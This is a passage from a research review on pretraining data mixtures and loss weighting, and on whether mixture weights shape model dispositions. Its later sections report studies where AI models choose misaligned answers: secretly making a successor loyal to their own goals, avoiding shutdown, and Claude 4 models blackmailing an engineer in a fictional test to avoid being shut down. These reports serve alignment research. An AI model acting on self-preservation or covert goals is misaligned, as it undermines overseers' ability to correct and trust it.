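The gains reported for these methods depend heavily on the baseline and the measure. In *Aioli*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared several methods with stratified sampling, which here gives every domain the same weight. They trained models with 160 million parameters on six combinations of two to seven SlimPajama domains, and measured perplexity averaged equally over the domains in each combination. The existing methods could use up to ten extra full-length runs to find their weights. Negative numbers in the table mean lower perplexity than stratified sampling.

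| Method | Combinations improved (of six) | Worst result | Result on all seven domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid search | 4 | +0.49 | +0.49 |
| Exponential mixing law | 4 | +1.64 | +1.64 |
| Skill-It | 5 | +0.55 | −0.18 |
| DoReMi | 3 | +6.90 | +0.70 |
| DoGE | 1 | +1.84 | +0.95 |
| Aioli | 6 | −0.20 | −0.24 |

Skill-It, DoReMi and DoGE are called online methods because they adjust the weights while a model trains. DoGE favours domains whose gradients point in the same direction as the gradient of the average loss. Skill-It measures beforehand how training on each domain affects the others.

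To explain the inconsistent results, Chen, Hu and colleagues show that each online method behaves as if it were lowering the average loss under the rule

next loss on i = current loss on i − Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · wⱼ

where Aᵢⱼ is the amount by which training on domain j would reduce the loss on domain i. The rule itself fits real training well, with an average R² of 0.95. The trouble lies in the values that the methods use for A. DoReMi, for example, in effect sets Aᵢⱼ to zero for every pair of different domains, as if practice on programming questions never helped with code. Methods whose values were closer to the measured ones tended to do better, but this accounted for only about half of the variation in results.

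This diagnosis doesn't apply to the exponential law, whose constants are fitted to real runs. The researchers suspect that ten runs were too few for the larger combinations. Olmix's rule would require 24 runs for seven domains, which fits that explanation. But Olmix still gained 10.8% over the natural distribution with roughly a third of its recommended runs, so having too few runs may not be the full explanation.

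Aioli, the researchers' own method, estimates A during the real training run. It spends part of each stage on mixtures dominated by one domain at a time, records how the losses change, and shifts the weights accordingly. This requires no extra training runs. Aioli beat stratified sampling by an average of 0.27 perplexity points. Because the weights keep changing, a full description of such a run would have to list them for each stage.

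Short test runs made the older methods much less reliable. When each method's test runs could total only half the length of the final run, the exponential law's mixture of all seven domains reached a perplexity of 37.7, worse than the 26.4 from stratified sampling. Letting Aioli adjust the weights during the final run improved 28 of 30 such results.

Chen, Hu and colleagues found stratified sampling hard to beat, while Olmix improved on the natural distribution by 11.6%, because the two studies used different targets and baselines. Chen, Hu and colleagues scored models on the average loss over the training domains, each counted equally. Stratified sampling trains on that same average, so a better mixture can gain only from differences in how hard the domains are and how much they help each other. Olmix targeted mathematics, code and common-sense tasks, and its baseline was the natural distribution,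 which nobody had chosen with those tasks in mind, so there was far more room for improvement.

Belenki and colleagues' results support this explanation, because they include both baselines and both kinds of target. On average perplexity over the training domains, equal weights beat the natural distribution, 8.08 to 8.45, and the best optimised mixture improved on equal weights by only 0.6%. On the question sets, the natural distribution beat equal weights, 20.81 to 22.86, and the mixture optimised for those questions improved on the natural distribution by 4% and on equal weights by 13%. The natural distribution also had higher accuracy than equal weights on the ten other tasks, 37.0% to 35.9%. Whether a method looks almost useless or clearly worthwhile on the same corpus can therefore depend on what its evaluators measure.

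DoReMi performed worse in the same study than in the original experiments on the Pile. A billion-parameter model trained with DoReMi weights for SlimPajama scored 36.4% on the ten tasks, slightly below one trained on the natural distribution. However, Belenki and colleagues took those weights from another group's paper, and DoReMi might have chosen different ones with their tokenizer and settings.

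Optimising a mixture for a particular benchmark does not always improve the score on it. Baniecki and colleagues chose mixtures of 40 domains for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model on each. The unoptimised natural distribution gave 21.4% correct answers. RegMix did worse, at 13.5%, while Olmix reached 29.4% and LinMix 33.7%. These are single runs by the developers of a competing method, so the exact ranking may not be reliable.

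### Does any target include a disposition?

A disposition is a tendency in how a model behaves, such as flattering users or admitting uncertainty, as distinct from what it is able to do. The methods discussed here optimise the following targets:

| Method | Outer objective |
|---|---|
| DoReMi | Largest excess loss on any training domain |
| DoGE, Skill-It, Aioli | Average loss over the training domains |
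| RegMix | Loss on one training domain |
| ByDoRe | Loss on a chosen validation set |
| Belenki and colleagues | Average loss on training domains, question sets or both |
| Olmix | Average bits per byte on 52 mathematics, code and common-sense tasks |
| LinMix | Bits per byte on a chosen benchmark or a held-out corpus |

These targets all reward a model for assigning high probability to certain text, either ordinary documents or correct answers, and none of them measures a disposition. Belenki and colleagues list safety and inclusion among the criteria they did not investigate.

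It doesn't follow that the chosen weights leave dispositions alone. Let d(w) be the rate at which a model trained with weights w flatters its users. A small change Δw in the weights changes this rate by about

Σⱼ (∂d/∂wⱼ) · Δwⱼ

The search picks Δw for its effect on the benchmarks, and nothing in the procedure pushes this sum towards zero or gives it a particular sign. The omission is harmless if the slopes ∂d/∂wⱼ are all negligible. Otherwise, optimising for benchmarks changes the disposition as a side effect, for better or worse, and the developer has no record of the change.

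This is more troubling when two mixtures have nearly the same predicted score. Suppose one has a predicted score of 0.7650 bits per byte with 3% of its text from argumentative forums, and another has 0.7655 with 12%. The difference is probably smaller than the error in the fit, so the developer could pick either with almost no loss of capability. An automatic search takes the first because its score is lower. If forum text affects how a model argues with people, that tiny difference in score has also influenced how this model argues.

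Adding a disposition, such as flattery, to the target would be fairly easy in the regression methods. As Belenki and colleagues point out, one set of proxies can serve several objectives, so a developer would only need to run another test on models it had already trained. In Olmix, one extra test would make up only 1/53 (1.9%) of the average, and small gains on other tests could easily outweigh it. A stronger approach would be to reject any mixture whose predicted flattery score exceeds a set level. If that score followed the same exponential law as the others, the problem would stay convex, with no misleading local optima, and Olmix's solver could still handle it.

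The harder part is measuring a disposition in a model with 30 million parameters, which can't hold a sensible conversation. A developer could compare the probabilities that the proxy gives to a flattering reply and a candid one, much as Olmix already scores correct answers. But Olmix justifies its small proxies with a rank correlation of 0.89 for average task scores in pretrained models. That isn't evidence that a proxy's preference between two replies predicts how a much larger model will behave after post-training.

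## Do mixture changes alter capabilities more than loss changes do?

Developers usually report the loss function but not the mixture weights, so it matters which affects a model more. When training text is plentiful, the mixture weights have the larger effect, at least compared with switching to another way of predicting the same text. The loss function can matter a great deal when training repeats scarce text dozens of times. In some cases the two effects can't be separated, because the change to the loss function is itself a change to the mixture weights.

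### Equal loss, different skills

The broadest evidence for the importance of data comes from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*. They compared over 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. For each one they measured the validation loss, on general text, and the test loss, on the correct answers to benchmark questions. Both losses fall as training proceeds, and plotting one against the other gives a curve of the form

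test loss = K · (validation loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that models trained on the given data could reach on the two kinds of text, and K and κ are fitted constants.

The researchers then trained new models, changing one part of the set-up at a time. A better optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates) might help a model reach a low loss sooner but leave it on the same curve. Two models with equal validation loss would then still have about equal test loss, whereas a change that moves the curve would make their test losses differ.

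Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially. The tokenizer and architecture had little effect, even when the architecture changed from Llama, a transformer, to Mamba, a state-space model with a quite different design. Model size, context length and optimiser settings had almost no effect. The table shows losses for models with about 420 million parameters after training on roughly 8 billion tokens.

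| Training data | Architecture | FineWeb-Edu text | HellaSwag | MMLU | Average test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 2.90 | 3.01 | 2.14 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 2.90 | 3.02 | 2.24 | 4.04 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.32 | 3.23 | 4.51 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.32 | 3.26 | 4.46 | 4.68 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.31 | 2.94 | 5.04 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.29 | 2.95 | 5.33 | 4.78 |

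Models trained on the Pile and models trained on C4 predict FineWeb-Edu text about equally well, but the C4 models do better on HellaSwag's everyday situations, while the Pile models do better on MMLU's exam questions. Swapping the architecture changes the HellaSwag loss by at most 0.03. The MMLU losses are less stable. A slightly smaller Mamba trained on FineWeb-Edu had a loss of 3.26 instead of 2.14.

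Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) use a working assumption in *Small-Scale Experiments* that models with the same perplexity should have the same capabilities, as long as the pretraining data stays the same. They call this the perplexity-capability correspondence.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues used standard loss functions throughout, so their results don't show that data matters more than the loss function. Nor do they make size or architecture unimportant, since a larger model can get much further along the same curve. There may also be exceptions. The researchers cite earlier work in which adding layers gradually during training changed how perplexity translated into accuracy, and some public models fell off the expected curve, possibly because they share parameters between their input and output layers.

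The experiments compared whole datasets, which differ in much more than their domain weights. The closest comparison to a change of weights was between public models trained on the Pile and those trained on a deduplicated version of it, and their curves differed only slightly. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that changing the validation corpus can exaggerate or even reverse one pretraining corpus's advantage over another.

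An experiment in *Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models* (2026) isolates the effect of the weights better. The researchers trained small models on two mixtures of the Pile, one with four times the usual weight on code-related domains and one with four times the usual weight on PubMed-related domains. They drew two separate training sets from each mixture and tracked the probabilities that the models assigned to a fixed set of texts. These probabilities diverged much more between mixtures than between two samples of the same mixture, so the weights mattered far more than which documents were sampled. The researchers judged the divergence by distances on a two-dimensional map, which can distort them.

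### More text, or more weight on the same text

*Beyond Data Schedule* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026), a study by researchers at Tsinghua University and ByteDance, is the most direct comparison of a data change with a loss change. It separates a domain's exposure, the number of its tokens the model sees, from its loss weight. The two are interchangeable in their effect on the expected gradient, but they differ in how much the gradient varies between batches.

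Suppose a batch has 128 texts and 16 of them are mathematics. To double the pull of mathematics, a developer can draw 32 mathematics texts or multiply the loss on the 16 by two. If the gradient on a single text has variance σ², the variance of mathematics' contribution to the batch average is

32 texts at normal weight: 32 · σ² / 128²

16 texts at double weight: 2² · 16 · σ² / 128² = 64 · σ² / 128²

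The second method doubles the variance, which seems to favour drawing more text. But drawing 16 more mathematics texts means drawing 16 fewer from other domains, so the gradients from those domains become noisier relative to their size.

Li and colleagues prove a result about this trade-off for a simple model with two linear regression tasks that share no parameters. In plain gradient descent, a loss weight acts like a separate learning rate, or step size, for each domain. The argument goes as follows:

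1. For any share p of the batch, some learning rate gives the domain its lowest expected final loss, V(p).
2. V(p) falls as p rises, because averaging over more samples reduces the noise.
3. Any other mixture gives one of the two domains a smaller share than before. That domain's loss must then be higher than its V at the old share, whatever learning rate the two domains have in common.

So no mixture change with a shared learning rate can match or beat the best loss weights on both domains at once, though it can beat them on one. The proof also assumes that training on one domain never helps with the other, which is unrealistic for web text and mathematics.

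*Sampling and Loss Weights in Multi-Domain Training* (Salmani, Worah and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason to set sampling weights and loss weights separately. In linear regression, where every domain follows the same underlying relation but some have noisier labels, the best loss weight is inversely proportional to the noise variance, so a domain with twice the variance should count half as much. Once the loss weights are fixed, the developer should draw more of each batch from domains with more variable gradients, to steady those gradients. A noisy domain may therefore need a low loss weight but more samples than that weight would suggest. The experiments cover linear and logistic regression, not language models.

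### Seven times the weight, or four times the text

Li and colleagues tested the distinction on models with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens. The "knowledge" domain consisted of web pages, and the mathematics domain consisted of problems with worked solutions, much like those in GSM8K. They varied the ratio of knowledge to mathematics in the data and, separately, the loss weights on the two domains.

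They also tested an automatic rule called LARE. It weights each domain in proportion to one over the square root of the running average of its loss, then rescales the weights so that the average token has a weight of one. If the losses were 3.0 on knowledge and 0.5 on mathematics (invented figures), a mathematics token would have √6, or about 2.4, times the weight of a knowledge token. The square root comes from a theoretical model in which a domain's gradient noise grows with the square root of its loss. Unlike the automatic mixture methods, LARE doesn't optimize for any benchmark or validation set.

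The table gives GSM8K accuracy for three optimisers, with MMLU accuracy in brackets. ActGD is the researchers' own optimiser. All ratios put knowledge first.

| Data ratio | Loss weights | AdamW | Muon | ActGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7:1 | 1:1 | 21.9% (31.3%) | 27.7% (31.4%) | 28.6% (31.8%) |
| 7:1 | 1:2 | 31.2% (32.0%) | 38.6% (32.3%) | 34.2% (32.7%) |
| 7:1 | LARE | 33.7% (31.4%) | 39.8% (32.2%) | 34.5% (32.0%) |
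| 7:1 | 1:7 | 41.4% (31.1%) | 49.0% (31.2%) | 47.3% (31.8%) |
| 1:1 | 1:1 | 54.7% (31.6%) | 59.9% (31.7%) | 54.9% (31.5%) |

Under ActGD, changing the ratio of knowledge text to mathematics from 7:1 to 1:1 raised the GSM8K score by 26 points, while LARE raised it by 6. These gains are not directly comparable because the two changes were very different in size. The mixture change quadrupled the amount of mathematics and cut the knowledge text by 43%, whereas LARE typically gave mathematics tokens two to three times the weight of knowledge tokens.

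The last two rows make a fairer comparison because they give mathematics the same effective weight, one through the loss and the other through the data. The loss excluded the question part of each mathematics problem and the first 100 tokens after each document boundary, so at 7:1 mathematics supplied 9.9% of the tokens counted in the loss, not 12.5%. Multiplying the loss on mathematics tokens by seven raises their share of the total weight to 43.6%, the same share they have at 1:1 with no multiplier.

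Changing only the loss gave 59% of the gain under AdamW, 66% under Muon and 71% under ActGD, with a quarter of the mathematics text. Most of the apparent benefit of extra mathematics data thus came from the extra weight on mathematics. The remaining gap of 8 to 13 points could come from seeing more distinct problems, from less noisy gradients, or from applying the loss weights only after the first 20,000 of 57,220 training steps.

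The MMLU scores are much less informative. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so each score has a sampling error of roughly 0.4 points, and most differences in the table are not much larger. Each entry also comes from a single training run. The gains on GSM8K are far too large for question sampling to explain, and they appear under all three optimisers.

### Same exposure, different models

An accurate mixture ratio can still give the wrong idea of what a run emphasised. When Li and colleagues used LARE on the 1:1 mixture, mathematics was 50% of the sampled tokens and about 43% of the tokens that counted in the loss. By the end of training it was 68% of the weighted objective, so each mathematics token counted about 2.7 times as much as a knowledge token. Under ActGD, this raised GSM8K from 54.9% to 59.7% and lowered MMLU from 31.5% to 30.6%.

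The order of the data matters too. Two further runs with Muon used the same amount of each domain as the 7:1 mixture but trained on the domains in separate stages. The model scored 36.6% on GSM8K when mathematics came last, but only 0.8% (10 of 1,319 problems) when it came first, down from 18.5% before the switch to knowledge text. The model trained on the ordinary mixture scored 27.7%. All three models saw 26.25 billion tokens of knowledge text and 3.75 billion of mathematics under the same loss.

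Some of this difference may come from the learning rate, which rose over the first 20,000 steps. The mathematics-first stage lasted about 7,150 steps, so it ended before the learning rate peaked. Putting mathematics last isn't reliably better than mixing, either. It scored 18.4% against 21.9% for the mixture under AdamW, and 11.5% against 28.6% under ActGD.

The benefit of loss weighting continued in longer runs. With code added and 240 billion training tokens, LARE raised GSM8K from 29.7% to 46.8%, and MBPP, a set of programming tasks, from 9.8% to 15.4%. Small models would have been a poor guide to these gains, since at 124 million parameters LARE cut the validation loss on mathematics by 5.7% but the GSM8K score fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Li and colleagues measured only benchmark performance and note that reweighting may also affect biases and harmful content.

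### Predicting the same text in another way

LARE changes how much each domain counts but still uses next-token cross-entropy on each text. Other methods replace or extend the prediction task itself, for example by having the model predict several tokens ahead or fill in missing words. In theory, these methods should have less effect, because the model's ideal answers still come from the frequencies in the training mixture. Changing the task can affect only how quickly and how closely a real model approaches those answers.

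Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several upcoming tokens at once, fits this expectation. According to *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Ling-V2 use it, partly because it can speed up text generation. *KORMo* (2025), a report on an open Korean model, compared it with next-token prediction on small models under identical conditions. Multi-token prediction scored slightly lower on average and clearly lower on several tasks, and the developers kept next-token prediction.

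*Diversity or Precision?* (2025) compares next-token losses whose shape depends on a few adjustable constants. After 500 billion tokens, three versions averaged 23.0%, 23.6% and 23.3% on four knowledge benchmarks. The version with all the constants at zero had gained 2.6 points over the last 125 billion tokens, about four times the gap between the highest and lowest averages.

Small differences like these may also come from tuning. When Lourie and colleagues tried random training settings on a model with 4 million parameters, only 7.9% of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss. At 134 million parameters, 28.1% did. A new loss function that looks slightly worse in a small model may need different settings.

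### When text is scarce

Masked diffusion is a larger departure from next-token prediction. Training hides a random fraction of a text's tokens, and the model predicts them from the visible tokens on both sides. To generate text, the model starts with every token hidden and fills them in over several steps. *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that there are still only a few controlled comparisons with next-token models.

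Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 diffusion models and 100 next-token models on small samples of C4. With 100 million distinct tokens and a single pass, the diffusion model had a much higher validation loss, 10.65 against 7.07. With many passes, the best diffusion model reached 3.55 and the best next-token model 3.71. The next-token model did best at about 50 passes, then began to overfit, while the diffusion model was still improving at 500. The diffusion model answered 68.7% of science questions correctly, compared with 58.1% for the next-token model, but the two did about equally well on a test of physical common sense.

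Switching from next-token prediction to diffusion changes how much repeated text is worth. In the formula for the value of repeated data, the constant r₁ was about 15 in earlier work on next-token models. In these experiments it was about 31 for next-token models and about 500 for diffusion models. 100 passes over a domain are worth about 31 passes of fresh text at r₁ = 31 and about 91 at r₁ = 500. A mixture weight that forces 100 passes over a small domain would therefore waste most of them under the next-token loss but few under the diffusion loss.

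Prabhudesai and colleagues suggest that diffusion helps because it makes the model predict the same text in many different orders. When they trained next-token models on the usual left-to-right order plus 15 random orderings, the loss after 100 passes came close to that of diffusion. The diffusion objective apparently works much like adding variety to the data.

Samuel and Charpentier (2025), in *Dual-objective Language Models*, combined the two losses in one model and measured the effect at several levels of repetition. They trained 50 models with 470 million parameters, each on 32 billion tokens in total. The scores below are averages over nine benchmarks, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 100.

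| Passes over the data | Next-token loss only | Best combination | Gain from the loss change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.1 | 26.9 | 0.8 |
| 32 | 22.0 | 23.9 | 1.9 |
| 128 | 9.4 | 19.1 | 9.7 |

Changing the loss hardly affected the score when the text was fresh, but doubled it when the model made 128 passes over the same text. Repetition still had the larger effect overall, lowering the score by 16.7 points under the ordinary loss and by 7.8 under the combined loss.

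The best combination at 128 passes gave next-token prediction a weight of one eighth, so the model trained on the text with that objective about 16 times. Samuel and Charpentier recommend about 16 such passes whenever text is scarce enough to repeat more than 32 times. Few developers would repeat a whole corpus that often, but a long run could repeat a small domain that often if nobody set a cap.

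### Losses that change what the model should learn

The theoretical argument for small effects applies only if the new loss has the same ideal answers as the old one, and some losses don't. *ESLM* (2025) describes a method that scores each token by the model's loss or uncertainty and keeps only the highest-scoring tokens in the training objective. According to the paper, this reshapes the effective training distribution as well as the loss.

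Such a rule changes the domain weights in the same way as a quality filter. Suppose a mixture is 80% web text and 20% code, and the rule keeps half of the web tokens but only a quarter of the code tokens, because code is easier to predict. Code's share of the objective then falls from 20% to 11%. LARE would raise code's share instead, since it gives more weight to domains with low losses. Two developers with the same published mixture could therefore emphasise code quite differently, and each could describe the change as an improvement to the loss.

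Knowledge distillation changes the training target more explicitly, by training a model to match the probabilities that a teacher model assigns to every possible next token. *Domain Mixture Design via Log-Likelihood Differences for Aligning Language Models* compares distillation with changing the mixture as ways to bring a new model as close as possible to a target model of the same size. The target model had 124 million parameters and was trained on the Pile with the share of code-related domains raised from 18.9% to 75.6%.

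The mixture method measures how well the target and the new model predict each domain, and gives more weight to domains that the target predicts better. The researchers recorded these weights at several points in a first run, averaged them, and trained the final model on the resulting fixed mixture. They measured the distance to the target by KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities.

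| Training method | Distance to target, new model | Distance to target, already pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Original Pile weights | 4.93 | 4.54 |
| Chosen mixture weights | 3.42 | 2.84 |
| Distillation plus next-token loss | 3.33 | 2.40 |
| Distillation only | 2.65 | 1.43 |

The mixture change achieved 66% of the reduction from pure distillation for the new model and 55% for the pretrained one. That is a lot for a method that never shows the final model the teacher's predictions, but the loss change still had the larger effect. It is therefore too strong to claim that mixture changes generally matter more than loss changes.

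The choice of target also favoured the mixture method, because the target differed from an ordinary Pile model mainly in its domain weights. When the researchers instead targeted Gemma-2B, a larger Google model with its own training data, the chosen weights reduced a new model's distance to it only from 17.9 to 14.6. They couldn't repeat the distillation comparison with Gemma-2B because the two models use different tokenizers.

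## Do mixture weights shape a model's dispositions?

Pretraining text can change how a model answers questions about its own conduct, even when that text is only 1% of the mixture. How much of the change survives post-training varies widely between experiments. Most of these experiments add specially written documents to the mixture, and few vary the weight of an ordinary domain, so they are better evidence of what pretraining text can do than of the effects of everyday mixture choices. The automatic methods for choosing mixtures don't measure dispositions, so developers who use them would be unlikely to notice such effects.

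### Adding documents about how AI systems behave

The main controlled experiment comes from Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The mixtures differed only in what they contained about AI:

- The baseline used the web text as it was.
- For the filtered model, a blocklist removed discussion of AI and stories about hostile machines, which together came to 9.3% of the pretraining data. Other web text took its place.
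- The third mixture added synthetic documents in which AI systems misbehave, at about 1% of all tokens.
- The fourth added a similar amount of text in which AI systems face the same temptations and behave well.

The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned answer. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. The misaligned answer always offers an advantage, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer before any post-training.

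| Questions | Baseline | AI text filtered out | Misaligned examples added | Aligned examples added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used to write the documents (2,671) | 45% | 31% | 51% | 9% |
| Held out (1,503) | 40% | 22% | 40% | 6% |

About 2,800 synthetic documents of each kind were based on each question in the first group, so the first row partly measures recall of similar stories. The held-out questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The aligned examples worked just as well on them, but the misaligned examples had no effect. Each mixture was trained only once, and the error bars cover eight prompt wordings, not differences between runs, so the rise from 45% to 51% could be partly chance. The fall to 9% is much too large for chance to be a likely explanation.

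The formula for an ideal model's predictions helps explain why 1% of the mixture can matter so much. Suppose, for illustration, that natural text resembling these dilemmas makes up 0.02% of the mixture, that the AI misbehaves in 45% of it, and that a question fits natural and synthetic text equally well. Synthetic text at 1% of the mixture then outweighs that natural text by 50 to 1. The ideal model predicts misconduct about 1% of the time if the AI always behaves well in the synthetic text, and about 99% of the time if it always misbehaves there.

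The real models moved most of the way to the first prediction and hardly at all towards the second. The formula doesn't explain this asymmetry. Midtraining included a billion tokens of ordinary multiple-choice questions, which may have caused it by making the models more likely to choose answers that sound correct. Tice and colleagues did observe that the model trained on misaligned examples seemed to become more aligned during midtraining, even though midtraining contained more of those examples. They have no clear explanation for this.

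Only the filtered mixture, of the three altered ones, changes the weight of text that was already in the data. It lowered misaligned choices by 14 points on the first group of questions and 18 on the second. This is fairly good evidence that ordinary decisions about the mixture can affect such answers. However, the blocklist removed technical writing about AI along with the science fiction, and nobody tested intermediate weights.

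### The same models after post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training: supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million example conversations, then preference training on 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the baseline chose the misaligned answer 34% of the time and the model with aligned examples chose it 9% of the time. The gap had shrunk from 36 points to 25.

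After post-training, the model given misaligned examples was less misaligned than the baseline, with or without the system prompt, though still more misaligned than the model given aligned examples. A developer who saw only the base models would therefore have ranked the misaligned and baseline mixtures in the wrong order. The researchers suggest that a model that has seen plenty of bad behaviour represents it more clearly, which makes it easier for post-training to suppress. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results. When they added misaligned documents only late in training, some models stayed worse after post-training.

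The post-training was also a rather weak test of whether the effect lasts, because its safety examples dealt mostly with toxic language and dangerous requests, whereas the questions were about deception and seeking power. The model with aligned examples even got slightly worse during post-training. The experiment therefore shows that the effect persists through post-training aimed at other behaviors.

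The model with aligned examples throughout was somewhat less capable. Its average over seven benchmarks fell from 49% to 45%, and its score on one of them, a set of easy science questions, fell from 85% to 74%. Here too, each figure comes from one run, and the researchers lacked the resources to measure how much such scores vary by chance.

### Does it matter when the text appears?

Tice and colleagues also trained the finished baseline on another billion tokens, half of them aligned examples. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned answer 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on aligned examples from the start (both figures apparently without the system prompt). The late examples made up about 0.09% of all the tokens in the run, roughly a tenth of the usual share, so they would look negligible in a table of weights for the whole run.

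In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about timing. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens and inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of the documents. In each comment, an imagined assistant responds to the preceding text in light of a written constitution, a list of principles for its conduct. The comments averaged 53 tokens, so together they made up only 0.55% of the mixture.

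One model was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, and another only in midtraining. The tokens that counted in the loss were the same for both, so their tables of whole-run weights would be identical. But the early comments led to better adherence to the constitution and fewer risky choices in moral dilemmas from an existing benchmark, while the late comments had almost no effect on either. Late comments worked at least as well as early ones for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests.

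The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Tice and colleagues' questions closely resemble their documents, and post-training directly teaches models to refuse harmful requests. Minder and colleagues' dilemmas are further from anything the models had trained on. Late text may be enough to change behaviour close to the training examples, while broader changes may need earlier exposure. Scale also seems to matter. On the dilemmas, the advantage of early over late comments was about 4 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, and 19 points for the larger model. This trend is based on only two models, but if it holds, small experiments will tend to miss the effect.

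The benefit also depended on post-training, where the fine-tuning conversations had the assistant speak in the same style as the comments. When Minder and colleagues used the same questions with ordinary answers, the improvement on the dilemmas mostly did not appear. They call the necessary link "persona binding", meaning that post-training has to attach the assistant to the character the model learned in pretraining.

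In another test, they removed every fine-tuning example that cited a particular article of the constitution. Averaged over five articles, the model with early comments still cited the missing article about 21% as often as it did after full fine-tuning, while the ordinary model never cited it. Some of what the first model learned in pretraining therefore affected its conversations.

### What does a multiple-choice answer show?

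When a base model picks option A or B, it estimates which answer would follow in text about an AI assistant. That estimate may not predict well what the model does when it writes code or runs a task over many steps. Tice and colleagues say that their test measures propensity for misconduct rather than the ability to carry it out, and their models were too weak for more realistic tests. Minder and colleagues also compared the probabilities of fixed options, because their small models often hedged or refused when asked for a full answer.

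Tests that force a model to agree or disagree with political statements can show a lean that its ordinary writing does not, because they rule out a balanced answer. Tam (2026) notes in *The Neutral Mask* that such tests usually find a left-leaning bias. Tam instead gave Llama 3.1 8B the openings of 84 sentences to continue. The post-trained version answered political prompts with balanced summaries. The base version often took a side, for example by continuing "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people".

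The most direct check is OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026. The researchers took a model the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, and trained copies on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' aligned or misaligned documents. A third copy skipped this step. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt tasks and strengthens whatever earns a high score. These stages used mathematics, coding and reasoning questions and included no safety training.

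On Tice and colleagues' own multiple-choice questions, the three models still came out in the expected order, though with smaller gaps. But in open conversation, the model trained on aligned documents and the one trained on misaligned documents scored about the same on most tests, and both did as well as or better than the model trained on neither. The model trained on misaligned documents did best on one test of concern for people's long-term well-being. In agentic tests, where a model acts through tools and has chances to cheat or hide what it is doing, the three models did not differ significantly on average.

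This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model simply imitates the AI systems it has read about. If it did, the two kinds of document should have pushed behaviour in opposite directions. The OpenAI researchers think that either kind may make misalignment more prominent to the model, so that it learns good behaviour faster in later training. They tested one dataset, inserted late, and note that more text or earlier insertion might work better. Even so, the result greatly weakens the case for using the 9% to predict how a model will behave.

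### How much can later training undo?

The strongest argument that post-training dominates is that a small amount of it can reverse the effect of a lot of earlier text. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, using an invented world where an AI clerk assigns ships' crews to trading runs. The clerk can either follow a charter that shares out the work fairly or pick the cheapest crew.

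1. The researchers trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text.
2. They fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the charter and the lowest price pointed to the same crew.
3. They tested it on assignments where the two disagreed. It followed the charter 90% of the time.
4. They repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, or 2%, replaced by ones where the clerk picks the cheapest crew against the charter. The rate fell to 13%.

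Both versions of the model endorsed the charter about equally often in conversation, so only asking them about their values would not have revealed the difference.

A model trained instead on text about profit-seeking clerks chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time after the same ambiguous fine-tuning. The earlier text determined the outcome when the fine-tuning examples were ambiguous, but lost its influence when a few of them were clear. A prior behaves this way when clear evidence arrives, though the analogy is loose because training doesn't weigh 164 examples against 190 million tokens by counting them.

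Reinforcement learning also weakened the effect. In another model, midtraining on the charter raised charter-following by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning, but by 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model could reason first, its reasoning often discussed the charter's rules, sometimes quoting them word for word, but it still chose the cheapest crew. Most of these results come from single runs in a deliberately simple setting.

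Experiments on real products have given more favourable results. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why Anthropic's Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. They concluded that safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, so when the model had tools and faced a dramatic situation, it reverted to what it had learned in pretraining about how AI systems behave in stories. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories of admirable AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement from such documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

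But the same study contains some of the best evidence for the power of post-training. Training on just 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advises users facing ethical dilemmas reduced average misconduct across three such tests from 22% to about 1%. Kutasov and colleagues' diagnosis and the charter experiment are reasonably consistent. Pretraining has the most influence on situations that post-training doesn't cover, and a developer can shrink that influence by covering more of them. But nobody can list every situation in advance. In the charter experiment, midtraining helped only moderately with rules that fine-tuning had left out, raising compliance from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another.

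Further training can also erode a disposition without contradicting it. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on roughly 2,500 documents linking AI assistants with compassion for animals. They trained a second copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They then fine-tuned both on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals and scored them on 26 questions about animal welfare.

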